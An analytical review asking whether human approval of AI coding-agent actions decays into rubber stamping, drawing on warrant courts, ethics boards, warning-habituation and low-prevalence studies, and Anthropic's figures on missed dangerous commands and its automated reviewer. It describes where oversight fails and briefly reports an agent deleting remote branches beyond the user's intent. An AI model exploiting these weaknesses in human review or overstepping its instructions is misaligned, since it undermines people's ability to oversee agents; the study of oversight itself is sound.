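# Does Mandatory Human Approval of AI Agent Actions Decay into Rubber Stamping?

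## What prior approval is and what a rubber stamp would be

Prior approval is a rule that an action may not go ahead until a named reviewer has agreed to it. In the United States, police officers generally need a judge's approval before they search a home, intelligence agencies need a court's before they wiretap a suspected spy on American soil, and many scientists need a committee's before they experiment on people. Many AI agents, which are AI systems that work towards a goal in several steps by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages, now need a person's approval before they take a risky step. Critics of all these arrangements complain that the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp and agrees to whatever arrives. That complaint needs a more precise meaning than it usually gets before anyone can check it.

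### A permission prompt

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry it out. When the agent needs permission, the programmer sees a message called a permission prompt. Anthropic's documentation shows one titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands). It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed, with four possible answers. The first, "Yes", runs the command once. The second runs it and saves a rule so that commands of this form no longer trigger a prompt in any later session on the same project. The third runs it and switches the session to an automated reviewer, a model or program that allows, blocks or passes on actions in place of a person. The fourth is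 "No".

The user can attach a comment to either answer. If the user answers "No" with a comment, the agent receives the comment and keeps working, but a "No" without one normally stops it. The agent receives a comment on a "Yes" only after the command has run, so a user who wants the command changed first has to answer "No".

The user knows better than anyone what the task was meant to achieve, but may not know what a command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under "test". If the agent changed that script earlier in the session, the command will do something different, but the approval prompt will look the same. A careful user can open the file and check, but the prompt does not show the script.

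Claude Code lists files, prints their contents and searches them without asking, so many of the most harmless actions never produce a prompt. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, terminal sessions now use the automated reviewer by default, and users can choose a setting called Manual mode if they want to be asked first. The automated reviewer still passes some decisions to the user, which is called escalation.

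### Three older institutions

A police officer applies for a search warrant by swearing to a written statement of facts, called an affidavit. A judge then decides whether it shows probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of over 33,000 applications in Utah, stresses how loose this standard is. When a 1982 survey asked 166 judges to express probable cause as a percentage of certainty, their answers ranged from 10% to 90%. The warrant must also limit the search to what the evidence justifies. An officer who has reason to look only for a large stolen television may not search the drawers. In Utah, the judge on call gets a message, logs in and opens a document that the officer has built from a template, with fields for the officer's qualifications, the facts, and the places and items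 to search. Nobody represents the person whose home would be searched. Lawyers call this an "ex parte" proceeding, meaning a one-sided review.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved or refused national security surveillance since 1978. Justice Department lawyers apply on behalf of the intelligence agencies, and eleven federal judges take weekly turns deciding. In most cases the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one. The term "foreign power" covers international terrorist groups as well as governments. Review is secret and, here too, one-sided, although the judge may ask an outside expert for an opinion. According to the court, review starts before the government formally applies, normally with a draft sent at least seven days ahead. A legal adviser on the court's staff questions the government about the draft and writes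 an analysis that points out any weaknesses. The judge reads both and indicates the likely decision. The government may then revise the application, withdraw it or file it unchanged.

A research ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) must approve research on people before it starts. Under US federal regulations, the board has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. They read the researcher's study plan and consent form and ask whether the risks have been kept low, whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risks, whether the choice of participants is fair, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it. For some low-risk studies, an experienced member may decide alone, but that member cannot refuse a study and must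 send a doubtful one to the full board.

### Sensitivity to content

A rubber stamp is a reviewer who would make the same decision whatever the request contained. A list of past decisions cannot establish whether a reviewer is a rubber stamp, because it does not show what they would have done with a different request. A judge who has signed a hundred warrants in a row may have read a hundred sound affidavits, or may have read none of them. Likewise, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is compatible with careful reading if nearly all the commands were fine.

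Let *c* be the probability that the reviewer refuses a request that deserves refusal, and *f* the probability that the reviewer refuses one that deserves approval. The decision depends on the merits to the extent that *c* exceeds *f*. A reviewer who approves everything is a rubber stamp and has *c* = *f* = 0. A reviewer who refused one request in ten at random would have *c* = *f* = 0.1. The second reviewer would have a lower approval rate but would be no better at telling bad requests from good ones.

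An approver's decision has to depend on the relevant content of the request. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges probably come to trust officers whose applications have been reliable and read other officers' applications with more suspicion. A judge who went entirely by the officer's name would be responding to something on the page, but would still be a rubber stamp for the trusted officers.

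Sensitivity is also narrower than effectiveness. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight of AI by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Prior approval gives reviewers one of those means, because nothing happens until they agree, but it cannot give them the ability to recognise a bad request.

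A law or regulation defines, however loosely, which requests courts and ethics boards should reject, but for an agent's user the standard is mostly the user's own intention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent started deleting branches on the remote copy of the project, when the user may have meant only the ones on the local machine. The same deletion would have been right for a user who did mean the remote ones. A test that uses obviously destructive commands therefore measures the easier part of the reviewer's job.

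### What can be measured

| Measure | What it is | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The share of all requests that the reviewer approves | A count of requests and decisions |
| Catch rate (*c*) | Of the requests that deserve refusal, the share that the reviewer refuses | An independent judgement of which requests were bad |
| False refusal rate (*f*) | Of the requests that deserve approval, the share that the reviewer refuses | An independent judgement of which requests were good |
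| Review time | The time from opening a request to deciding on it | A record of when the reviewer opened it |
| Rate of required changes | The share of requests that change because of the reviewer | Records of drafts as well as final versions |

The approval rate is nearly always available, which is probably why so much of the argument is about it. Data on review time are much rarer. As far as de Figueiredo and colleagues know, Utah's system is the only one that records when a judge first opens an application. Even that gives only an upper limit on review time, because a judge may open an application and then turn to something else.

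Changes that a reviewer requires are recorded only if someone keeps track of drafts. Reggie Walton (2013), then the surveillance court's presiding judge, told the Senate that the approval rate of over 99% in press reports was based only on final applications, and that 24.4% of matters over three months had undergone substantive changes as a result of the court's inquiry or action. He added that it can be a judgement call whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it. The court now has two sets of published figures for the same reason, as the Attorney General's statistics have generally started from the final application, while those of the federal courts' administrative office start from the draft. With a permission prompt, the closest equivalent of a required change is a "No" with a comment, which looks the same as a flat refusal if only approvals and refusals are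 counted.

Catch rates and false refusals are the measures that bear directly on the definition, but for courts they are usually unknown. Utah's courts told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they do not keep refused affidavits, so the researchers could not read what judges had turned down. They also could not say what share of all affidavits should have been approved. Search outcomes can't replace these measures, because probable cause is a matter of likelihood and an officer may have had good grounds for a search that found nothing.

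Agents are easier to study because an experimenter can plant a known bad request among the real ones and see whether the reviewer refuses it. The experimenter also needs to measure how often the reviewer refuses good requests, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every bad one. Anthropic's figures for an early version of its automated reviewer show the trade-off between missed oversteps and wrongful blocks. A quick first check, tuned to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that overstepped the user's wishes and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second check on the actions the first had flagged cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the set of real oversteps contained only 52 cases.

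### Four meanings of "decay"

People who say that approval decays may mean any of four things, and the difference affects which remedies work. For example, shorter shifts might help a reviewer who tires by the afternoon, but they won't help one who never read the requests.

One claim is that people pay less attention as they answer many similar requests within a session, which is usually called approval fatigue. To show this, an experimenter needs to measure how often people catch a bad request at different points in a session, preferably by planting the request at random. In Anthropic's planted test, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which suggests that attention does fall. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been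 quicker to click from the start.

A different claim is that review worsens over a reviewer's career. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from fatigue. Repeated requests make approval reflexive, whereas over a longer time overseers may lose the skill and knowledge the job requires. Rest should cure the fatigue but not the loss of skill. Testing the claim would require following the same reviewers for years as they judged comparable requests. de Figueiredo and colleagues find that a judge's tenure correlates strongly with review time and with the likelihood of approval, but a correlation across judges cannot show that any one judge changed. Long-serving judges may have different professional backgrounds from newer ones, and a judge who knows the forms well may read them faster without missing anything. Coding agents have not been in wide use long enough for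 anyone to have a comparable long-term record of their users.

An institution can also become less careful over time, even if no individual reviewer is tired, as caseloads grow or new members learn lax habits from old ones. Judges on the surveillance court serve at most seven years, so individual fatigue alone could not explain a long decline there. Testing for such a decline requires one measure, recorded the same way for decades on a similar mix of requests. The court began counting the changes it caused only in 2013, thirty-five years after Congress created it, so the count has no early baseline for comparison. Walton also noted that the statute, the court's rules and its staffing had all changed in the few years before the count began.

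Finally, review may have been cursory from the start, in which case nothing has decayed. For warrants, de Figueiredo and colleagues cite two legal scholars who in 1965 already described judges' part in law enforcement as "often perfunctory", and a 1985 study whose observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. The median in Utah between 2017 and 2020 was three minutes. The places and procedures differ, and review time doesn't measure how many problems judges catch, but these figures give no sign that judges used to be more careful. People reviewing agent actions could be cursory from the very first prompt, before fatigue sets in, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

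### Four positions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that fatigue weakens approval in the short run and the loss of critical skills weakens it in the long run. Walton's letters support the view that a high approval rate can go with real review, because the government rewrites or withdraws weak applications before the official count begins. Anthropic is among those who would ask people less often and leave routine decisions to an automated reviewer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts do not make people safe, but wants more independent evidence about the automated reviewer. Gaube and colleagues think review can be designed to stay substantive if overseers are trained and have enough time and clear responsibilities. Mitchell and colleagues, though pessimistic about current practice, propose similar remedies.

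## The case that repeated approval wears down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." To approve an agent's actions well, a person has to know what the agent is doing, judge it critically and understand the work well enough to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with the agent weakens all three abilities. The person who checks the agent is also the person who wants the task finished, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. On this view, users become less able to stop an agent when it goes wrong as the agent becomes able to do more alone.

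The argument is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) observes that when engineers automate the work of running an industrial plant or flying an aircraft, they leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Operators who no longer run the process by hand lose skill at it, yet they have to take over just when something unusual has happened and the job demands more skill than average. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

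Watching the machine is hard too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to say whether its decisions are acceptable, and if the two disagree, nobody knows which to believe.

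That applies only partly to AI agents, because the user knows what the task was for. A programmer who can't follow a command may still know that nobody asked for anything to be deleted. A permission prompt also holds the action until the approver answers, so the approver can't miss it the way an operator can miss a light that comes and goes on a control panel, but can still answer without reading it. Several mechanisms could lead approvers to stop reading, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

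### Habituation to repeated warnings

People respond less to something they have seen before, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas had already fallen sharply the second time a person saw a warning.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the effect over five consecutive days in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Fifteen people lay in a scanner at the same hour each day and rated the severity of on-screen warnings while a device tracked their eyes. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. The researchers mixed in images that participants hadn't seen before, which let them separate habituation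 from tiredness.

They then ran an experiment outside the laboratory, in which 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Each weekday for three weeks, a student chose three of ten apps to install and rank. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told students to refuse any app that asked for permission to do any of four things, such as delete their photos or charge their credit card, and every student had passed a quiz on the list. About a third of the 7,248 warnings included a forbidden permission. The share of these apps that students refused fell from 87% to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

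These percentages are catch rates, and they fell even though students saw fewer than five warnings a day. In the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted, each further warning of the unchanging kind cut the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. This small effect compounds, and over the 71 warnings that the average student saw, it would turn odds of 8 to 1 in favour of refusal into roughly even odds.

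The 21-point gap between the groups is probably due to attention. Students may also have relaxed because they learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. But the apps were equally harmless for both groups, and a new colour or animation contains no information about risk.

### Bad requests that are rare

In the app store, one warning in three deserved refusal. Dangerous commands from a coding agent are presumably much rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target miss it far more often when few of the pictures contain one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), later studies found the same weakness in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and it has proved hard to correct.

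Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary caseload of fourteen radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

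If asking for further tests counts as a refusal, radiologists caught 70% of cancers in the clinic and 88% in the laboratory. Their false refusal rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference may be due to chance. This suggests that radiologists who expect few cancers want stronger evidence before they flag one. The two readings differed in other ways, since the clinic reading was ordinary work and the laboratory reading was a three-hour exercise. But Evans and colleagues reasonably expect people to try harder when they think the patients are real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic.

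People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if it rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from game players who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver who watches for deletions might likewise overlook a rarer command, such as one that sends a password to an outside server.

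Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the answer affects whether approval should get worse over a session. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had answered too fast. A person can answer too fast from the first approval prompt. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to boredom. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls, with the T appearing in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was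 rare. If long runs of harmless requests also make people's minds wander, approval should get worse as the runs go on.

Dewis and colleagues also found that people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer when there was no target, so a long review time does not prove that the reviewer was paying attention.

### Deference to the machine

Unlike a mammogram, an agent's request comes with a recommendation. The agent has already chosen the command and often explains why, so the person approving it always sees the agent's answer first. This can lead to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add a related bias called anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own.

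Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies they cite, people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such shortcuts are practical, and they give no figures for how many bad actions get through as a result. This makes their case weaker here than for habituation, where Vance and colleagues measured refusals directly.

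Unlike these biases, complacency takes time to develop. Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, so a very reliable agent would probably get less scrutiny than an error-prone one. But people can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

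### Volume and repetition in medicine

Doctors' computers warn them about drug interactions and remind them of overdue tests, and doctors dismiss most of these messages. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared two explanations. One is overload, where people get too many messages to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, where people respond to a new message at first but gradually stop noticing it as it recurs. The study used records of about 1.6 million messages to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013.

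Overload fitted the data better. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues also followed six reminders from the month the clinics introduced them. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and it may have dropped because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine.

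Mitchell and colleagues cite Ancker and colleagues on how acceptance shifts with fatigue. That shift was associated with the number and repetition of messages, but there was no general decline over time, which complicates the view that repetition alone wears people down. However, there were only six new reminders, and clinicians who typically received over 5,000 messages a year may already have been fatigued before the reminders arrived. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues describe, responses to one kind of alert did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues also could not tell which dismissals were mistakes. Vance and colleagues knew which apps deserved refusal, so their experiment is closer to the question of whether approvers stop catching bad requests.

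If the medical pattern carries over to agents, the number of prompts per task and the share that repeat an earlier question will matter more than how long someone has used the agent. Reports of fatigue may be a poor guide, though, because an approver who never reads the prompts may not feel tired of them. The interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) includes a participant who felt no fatigue from ineffective alerts because staff did not rely on them.

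### Loss of the skill needed to judge

Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use. The automated plants of 1983 could rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would get so little practice.

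Mitchell and colleagues extend this to agents. A programmer who learned to write code by hand can still read what an agent writes, but a beginner who starts with an agent may never learn enough to judge its work. Even an expert may struggle when the agent uses an unfamiliar programming language. The argument is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. For example, they cite early findings that people who used a language model to write essays showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Those findings are little help in predicting whether a programmer will recognise a dangerous command after two years of using an agent.

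### Why the default answer matters

A reviewer who stops thinking still has to answer, and will probably give the answer that takes least effort. In the best-known study of tired decision-makers, that answer was refusal. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Each judge decided 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, with a snack break and a lunch break dividing the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a break.

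Danziger and colleagues suggest that judges who had made many decisions in a row defaulted to leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusing a request was also less work than granting one. It took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4, and the written decisions were about half as long. A judge who refused every request at the end of a session would be rubber-stamping as much as one who approved them all.

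The effect is suspiciously large. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% means the odds of success were 35 times higher at the start of a session than at the end. Danziger and colleagues had tentatively blamed mental depletion, but 23 laboratories tested for depletion with 2,142 people and found almost no effect. The order of cases might also explain some of the decline. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for this, but Glöckner notes that they did not report whether it was still as steep.

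Glöckner also showed that a similar pattern could arise without any fatigue. In the simulation, a judge decided each case on its merits, took cases in random order, and ended a session early rather than start a case that would run past the break. Successful requests take longer, so with five minutes left, only 12% of them would fit before the break, compared with 46% of unsuccessful ones. The last cases in a session were therefore nearly all refusals, and the next session opened with a long case that the judge had put off.

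This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long a case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say judges did not know the details in advance. But Glöckner found that some decline could appear without such guesses when the simulation included two features of the original data: Danziger and colleagues had dropped the last 5% of rulings from each session, and consecutive rulings tended to be alike. The parole study is therefore weak evidence that tired judges refuse more often, and it gives no reliable estimate of how much more.

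Some other evidence supports the idea that tired people choose the default. Danziger and colleagues cite a study in which German car buyers were more likely to accept the manufacturer's standard option late in a long series of choices. For someone using an agent, approving is easier because it lets the work continue, whereas refusing either stops the work or means typing an explanation. The students in the app experiment had a similar incentive, since refusing one app meant finding another. If an agent treated silence as refusal and carried on with other work, the same fatigue might produce delays instead of careless approvals.

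### Which mechanisms predict decline

| Mechanism | When review should be poor | Would a rest help? |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Increasingly, as similar prompts repeat | Partly |
| Expecting few bad requests | As soon as the reviewer has learned that they are rare | Probably not |
| Mind wandering | During long, monotonous runs of harmless requests | Probably |
| Automation bias and anchoring | From the first prompt | No |
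| Complacency | Increasingly, as the agent builds up a good record | Probably not |
| Overload | Whenever there are many prompts, or many repeats | Only if fewer prompts follow |
| Loss of skill | Increasingly, over months or years | No, but practice might |

Several of these causes can operate at once, so a low catch rate late in a session does not show that the reviewer did well earlier. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, testers let most of them through even early in a session. Fatigue may have added to the misses, but it can't explain most of them.

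### Whether people or tools will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. That makes the task harder, but it does not show that people can't learn it. The app experiment is a better reply, because students got worse over three weeks of practice. But they never suffered for a bad decision, and a programmer whose agent deletes the wrong files will probably be more careful next time.

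People may also adapt by paying less attention. Evans and colleagues point out that it is usually sensible to be slow to report something very rare. Someone who applies that rule to a reliable agent will approve more and read less. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and the reviewer misses 30% of them, as the radiologists did in the clinic, three bad requests get through. If 500 were bad and the reviewer missed only 12%, 60 would get through. A better agent can therefore do less harm even as its reviewer gets worse, unless the few remaining mistakes are much more serious. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about such rare, serious mistakes, and they add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

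Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and fuller logs would help. But they argue that an explanation is useful only to someone with the attention and skill to assess it, and that a wrong or persuasive one can make people trust the agent too much. They also doubt that any interface alone can overcome the fatigue of a long session or make up for a user's lack of expertise. The app experiment suggests that a better interface can help without solving the problem. Varying the look of the warnings prevented about two thirds of the decline, but by the end, students who saw the varied warnings were still installing nearly a quarter of the apps they knew they should refuse.

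## The case that a high approval rate can go with real review

Careful reviewers approve nearly everything when almost all the requests they receive are good, just as reviewers who have stopped paying attention do. Some legal scholars add that review can be the reason the requests are good, because applicants who expect a careful reading drop their weakest requests and fix others, leaving little to refuse.

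### What an approval rate can reveal

Let *p* be the share of requests that are bad, meaning that they deserve refusal. As before, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false refusal rate. The reviewer rightly refuses a share *p* × *c* of all requests and wrongly refuses a share (1 − *p*) × *f*, so:

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are bad. The table compares six reviewers. Two of them catch bad requests at the rate found in Anthropic's planted test, in which 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command.

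| Reviewer | *c* | *f* | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Misses most bad requests | 13.6% | 0% | 1.4 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Misses most bad requests and refuses some good ones | 13.6% | 2% | 1.4 | 19.8 | 97.9% |
| Catches every bad request but refuses some good ones | 100% | 2% | 10 | 19.8 | 97.0% |
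| Refuses 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 0.3 | 29.7 | 97.0% |

Reviewers who never refuse a good request all have approval rates between 99% and 100%, however many bad requests they catch. A few false refusals lower the rate more than catching every bad request does. The fourth reviewer refuses twice as many requests as the perfect one and so looks stricter, but lets through almost nine in ten of the bad ones. One of the last two reviewers catches every bad request and the other doesn't read the requests, yet both have the same approval rate as Claude Code's users.

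The approval rate limits the share of bad requests a reviewer can have caught. A reviewer who refuses only 3 requests in 1,000 can't have caught more than 3 bad ones, so if 10 were bad, the catch rate is at most 30%. An approval rate close to 100% means that bad requests are very rare or that the reviewer misses most of them. Judges in Utah eventually approve 98% of warrant applications, and de Figueiredo and colleagues think both explanations play a part.

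Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve reflexively. Its planted test is much better evidence of this. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no. But plans probably need correcting more often than routine commands do, so users would reject plans more often even if they read both with equal care.

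### Why weak requests might never arrive

Clarke notes in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that the court refused only eleven of 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012. Clarke argues that these requests were not a random sample of the surveillance that agencies would have liked to carry out. An application takes time to prepare, and lawyers who meet the same judges repeatedly would be embarrassed to keep losing. After thousands of applications, they also know what the judges want, so they have no reason to file a request they know will fail.

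A lawyer might still file an uncertain request, such as one with an 80% chance of success, and enough of these would pull the approval rate well below 100%. Clarke answers that the judge indicates the likely decision early, so the lawyers know which of these requests to improve or drop before they file.

If this argument is right, other one-sided proceedings with experienced applicants should have similar approval rates, and Clarke finds that they do. Judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for wiretaps in criminal investigations between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they also approved 760 of 763 requests for warrants that let investigators search a place and tell the owner later. For those warrants, investigators have to justify the delay as well as the search. James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, attributed its approval rate to a low legal standard, but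 Clarke points out that approval rates are no lower where applicants have more to prove. This is what one would expect if applicants adjust to the standard they face.

However, a judge who signed everything would also approve the same share under any standard, so these figures fit both explanations equally well. Clarke accepts that the other proceedings might be rubber stamps too, but says the problem would then lie with one-sided review in general rather than with this court.

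De Figueiredo and colleagues note that a police officer's job is to catch offenders, not to protect suspects' privacy. But an officer gains nothing from an application that the judge refuses, and may gain little from a warrant that another court later overturns. Officers also want a quick answer, so they have a reason to write applications that are easy to check. The argument depends on officers believing that the judge will read what they send.

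Steinberg (2010), in *Zealous Officers and Neutral Magistrates*, gives more of the credit to police departments, arguing that officers in professional departments receive considerable training in search law and face discipline when their mistakes lead a court to exclude evidence. Steinberg thinks less of the magistrates, who often approve boilerplate applications in minutes and sometimes have no formal legal training. On this account, most approvals could be correct despite cursory review, because training and discipline would keep the applications good. Removing the magistrate might then make little difference.

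### Screening and repair

Approval rates may also be high because someone else has already refused the weak requests. *In the Absence of Scrutiny* (Gulati, Knight and Levi, 2013) reports interviews with about thirty judges, nearly all of whom had served as federal magistrate judges, the officials who handle most federal warrants. All of them expected a federal prosecutor to initial each application or otherwise stand behind it, and in some cases the prosecutor wrote it. The judges said that weak applications were rare and came mainly from state officers or from federal agencies that seldom apply, such as the parks service. One would expect this pattern if screening and experience improve applications.

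The judges disagreed about whether to help applicants improve a weak request. Some said only that there was no probable cause, because they thought advice would put them on the prosecution's side. Others pointed out the weakness or asked the officer for more facts, and often learned that the officer had left important evidence out of the affidavit. A judge who does this may improve many applications while refusing almost none.

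These are judges' descriptions of their own work, and Gulati and colleagues did not accept them entirely. The judges insisted that they never deferred to the prosecutor's opinion, but struggled to explain what the prosecutor's approval was for. One denied scrutinising prosecutors more closely if they had sent weak applications before, which suggests that a poor application may harm a prosecutor's reputation less than Clarke's argument assumes. Gulati and colleagues concluded that the judges spent a good deal of time on warrants, but that the process was highly ritualised.

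A final approval rate can leave out earlier refusals, as Utah's records show. Judges there refused 6.2% of applications on first submission, and officers withdrew another 3.9% before a decision. Officers later won approval for about seven in ten of these. If they added missing evidence or narrowed the search, the first refusal served its purpose, even though the application is counted as an approval. But they may instead have resubmitted much the same document until a judge signed it. Officers submitted one application seventeen times. Only the refused versions could show which happened, and Utah's courts do not keep them.

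### When the threat of refusal deters

A simple model shows how good a reviewer has to be to discourage bad requests. Suppose an applicant knows that a request is bad. If it passes, the applicant gains *g*, and if the reviewer refuses it, the applicant loses *L*. It passes with probability 1 − *c*, so the applicant expects to gain (1 − *c*) × *g* − *c* × *L*. This is negative, and the applicant is better off not applying, only when

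*c* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If an applicant would lose as much from a refusal as they would gain from an approval, the reviewer has to catch more than half of bad requests to deter them. If they would lose nine times as much, catching just over 10% is enough. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, deters only applicants who would lose more than about 6.4 times what they would gain.

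If a refusal brings no loss, the threshold rises to 100%, because any chance of success makes applying worthwhile. An applicant who can try again will probably succeed eventually. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and judges each attempt independently, someone who sends the same bad request seventeen times has an 83% chance of getting it approved. If every refusal brings the loss *L*, being allowed to try again doesn't change the threshold, because each attempt has the same odds and stakes as the first.

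If applicants can choose their reviewer, only the most lenient reviewer's catch rate matters. Utah officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they had often held an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. Claude Code keeps an agent from retrying indefinitely by going back to asking the user after its automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But this passes the decision to a person, and in Anthropic's test people caught far fewer of the dangerous commands than the automated reviewer, which caught 89%. A person who knows about the earlier blocks may be more careful than those testers were.

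Penalties after approval also matter, because they reduce *g*. If a court is likely to throw out the evidence from a bad search, the officer has less to gain from a bad warrant. But courts rarely throw out evidence. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, in which defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%.

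The Supreme Court weakened this penalty in *United States v. Leon* (1984), which lets prosecutors use evidence from a faulty warrant if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. The majority thought that magistrates might become more careful. Justice Brennan, who dissented, expected magistrates to become less careful and the police to put as little as possible into their applications. Gulati and colleagues tried to test these predictions by comparing what searches had found before and after the ruling, but gave up because the records were too vague and too few dated from before 1984. The judges they interviewed gave no sign that scrutiny had slackened, but without that comparison, the ruling's aftermath does not clearly show whether deterrence works.

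The model applies only to people who know their request is bad. An officer who overrates the evidence won't be deterred, so someone still has to notice the mistake.

Deterrence may also weaken the review it depends on. When few applicants send bad requests, reviewers come to expect good ones, and people often miss what they rarely see, as the radiologists did in the clinic. The approval rate would stay close to 100%, and applicants might not notice the weaker review for years because they have stopped sending the bad requests that would reveal it.

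### Evidence that could settle the question

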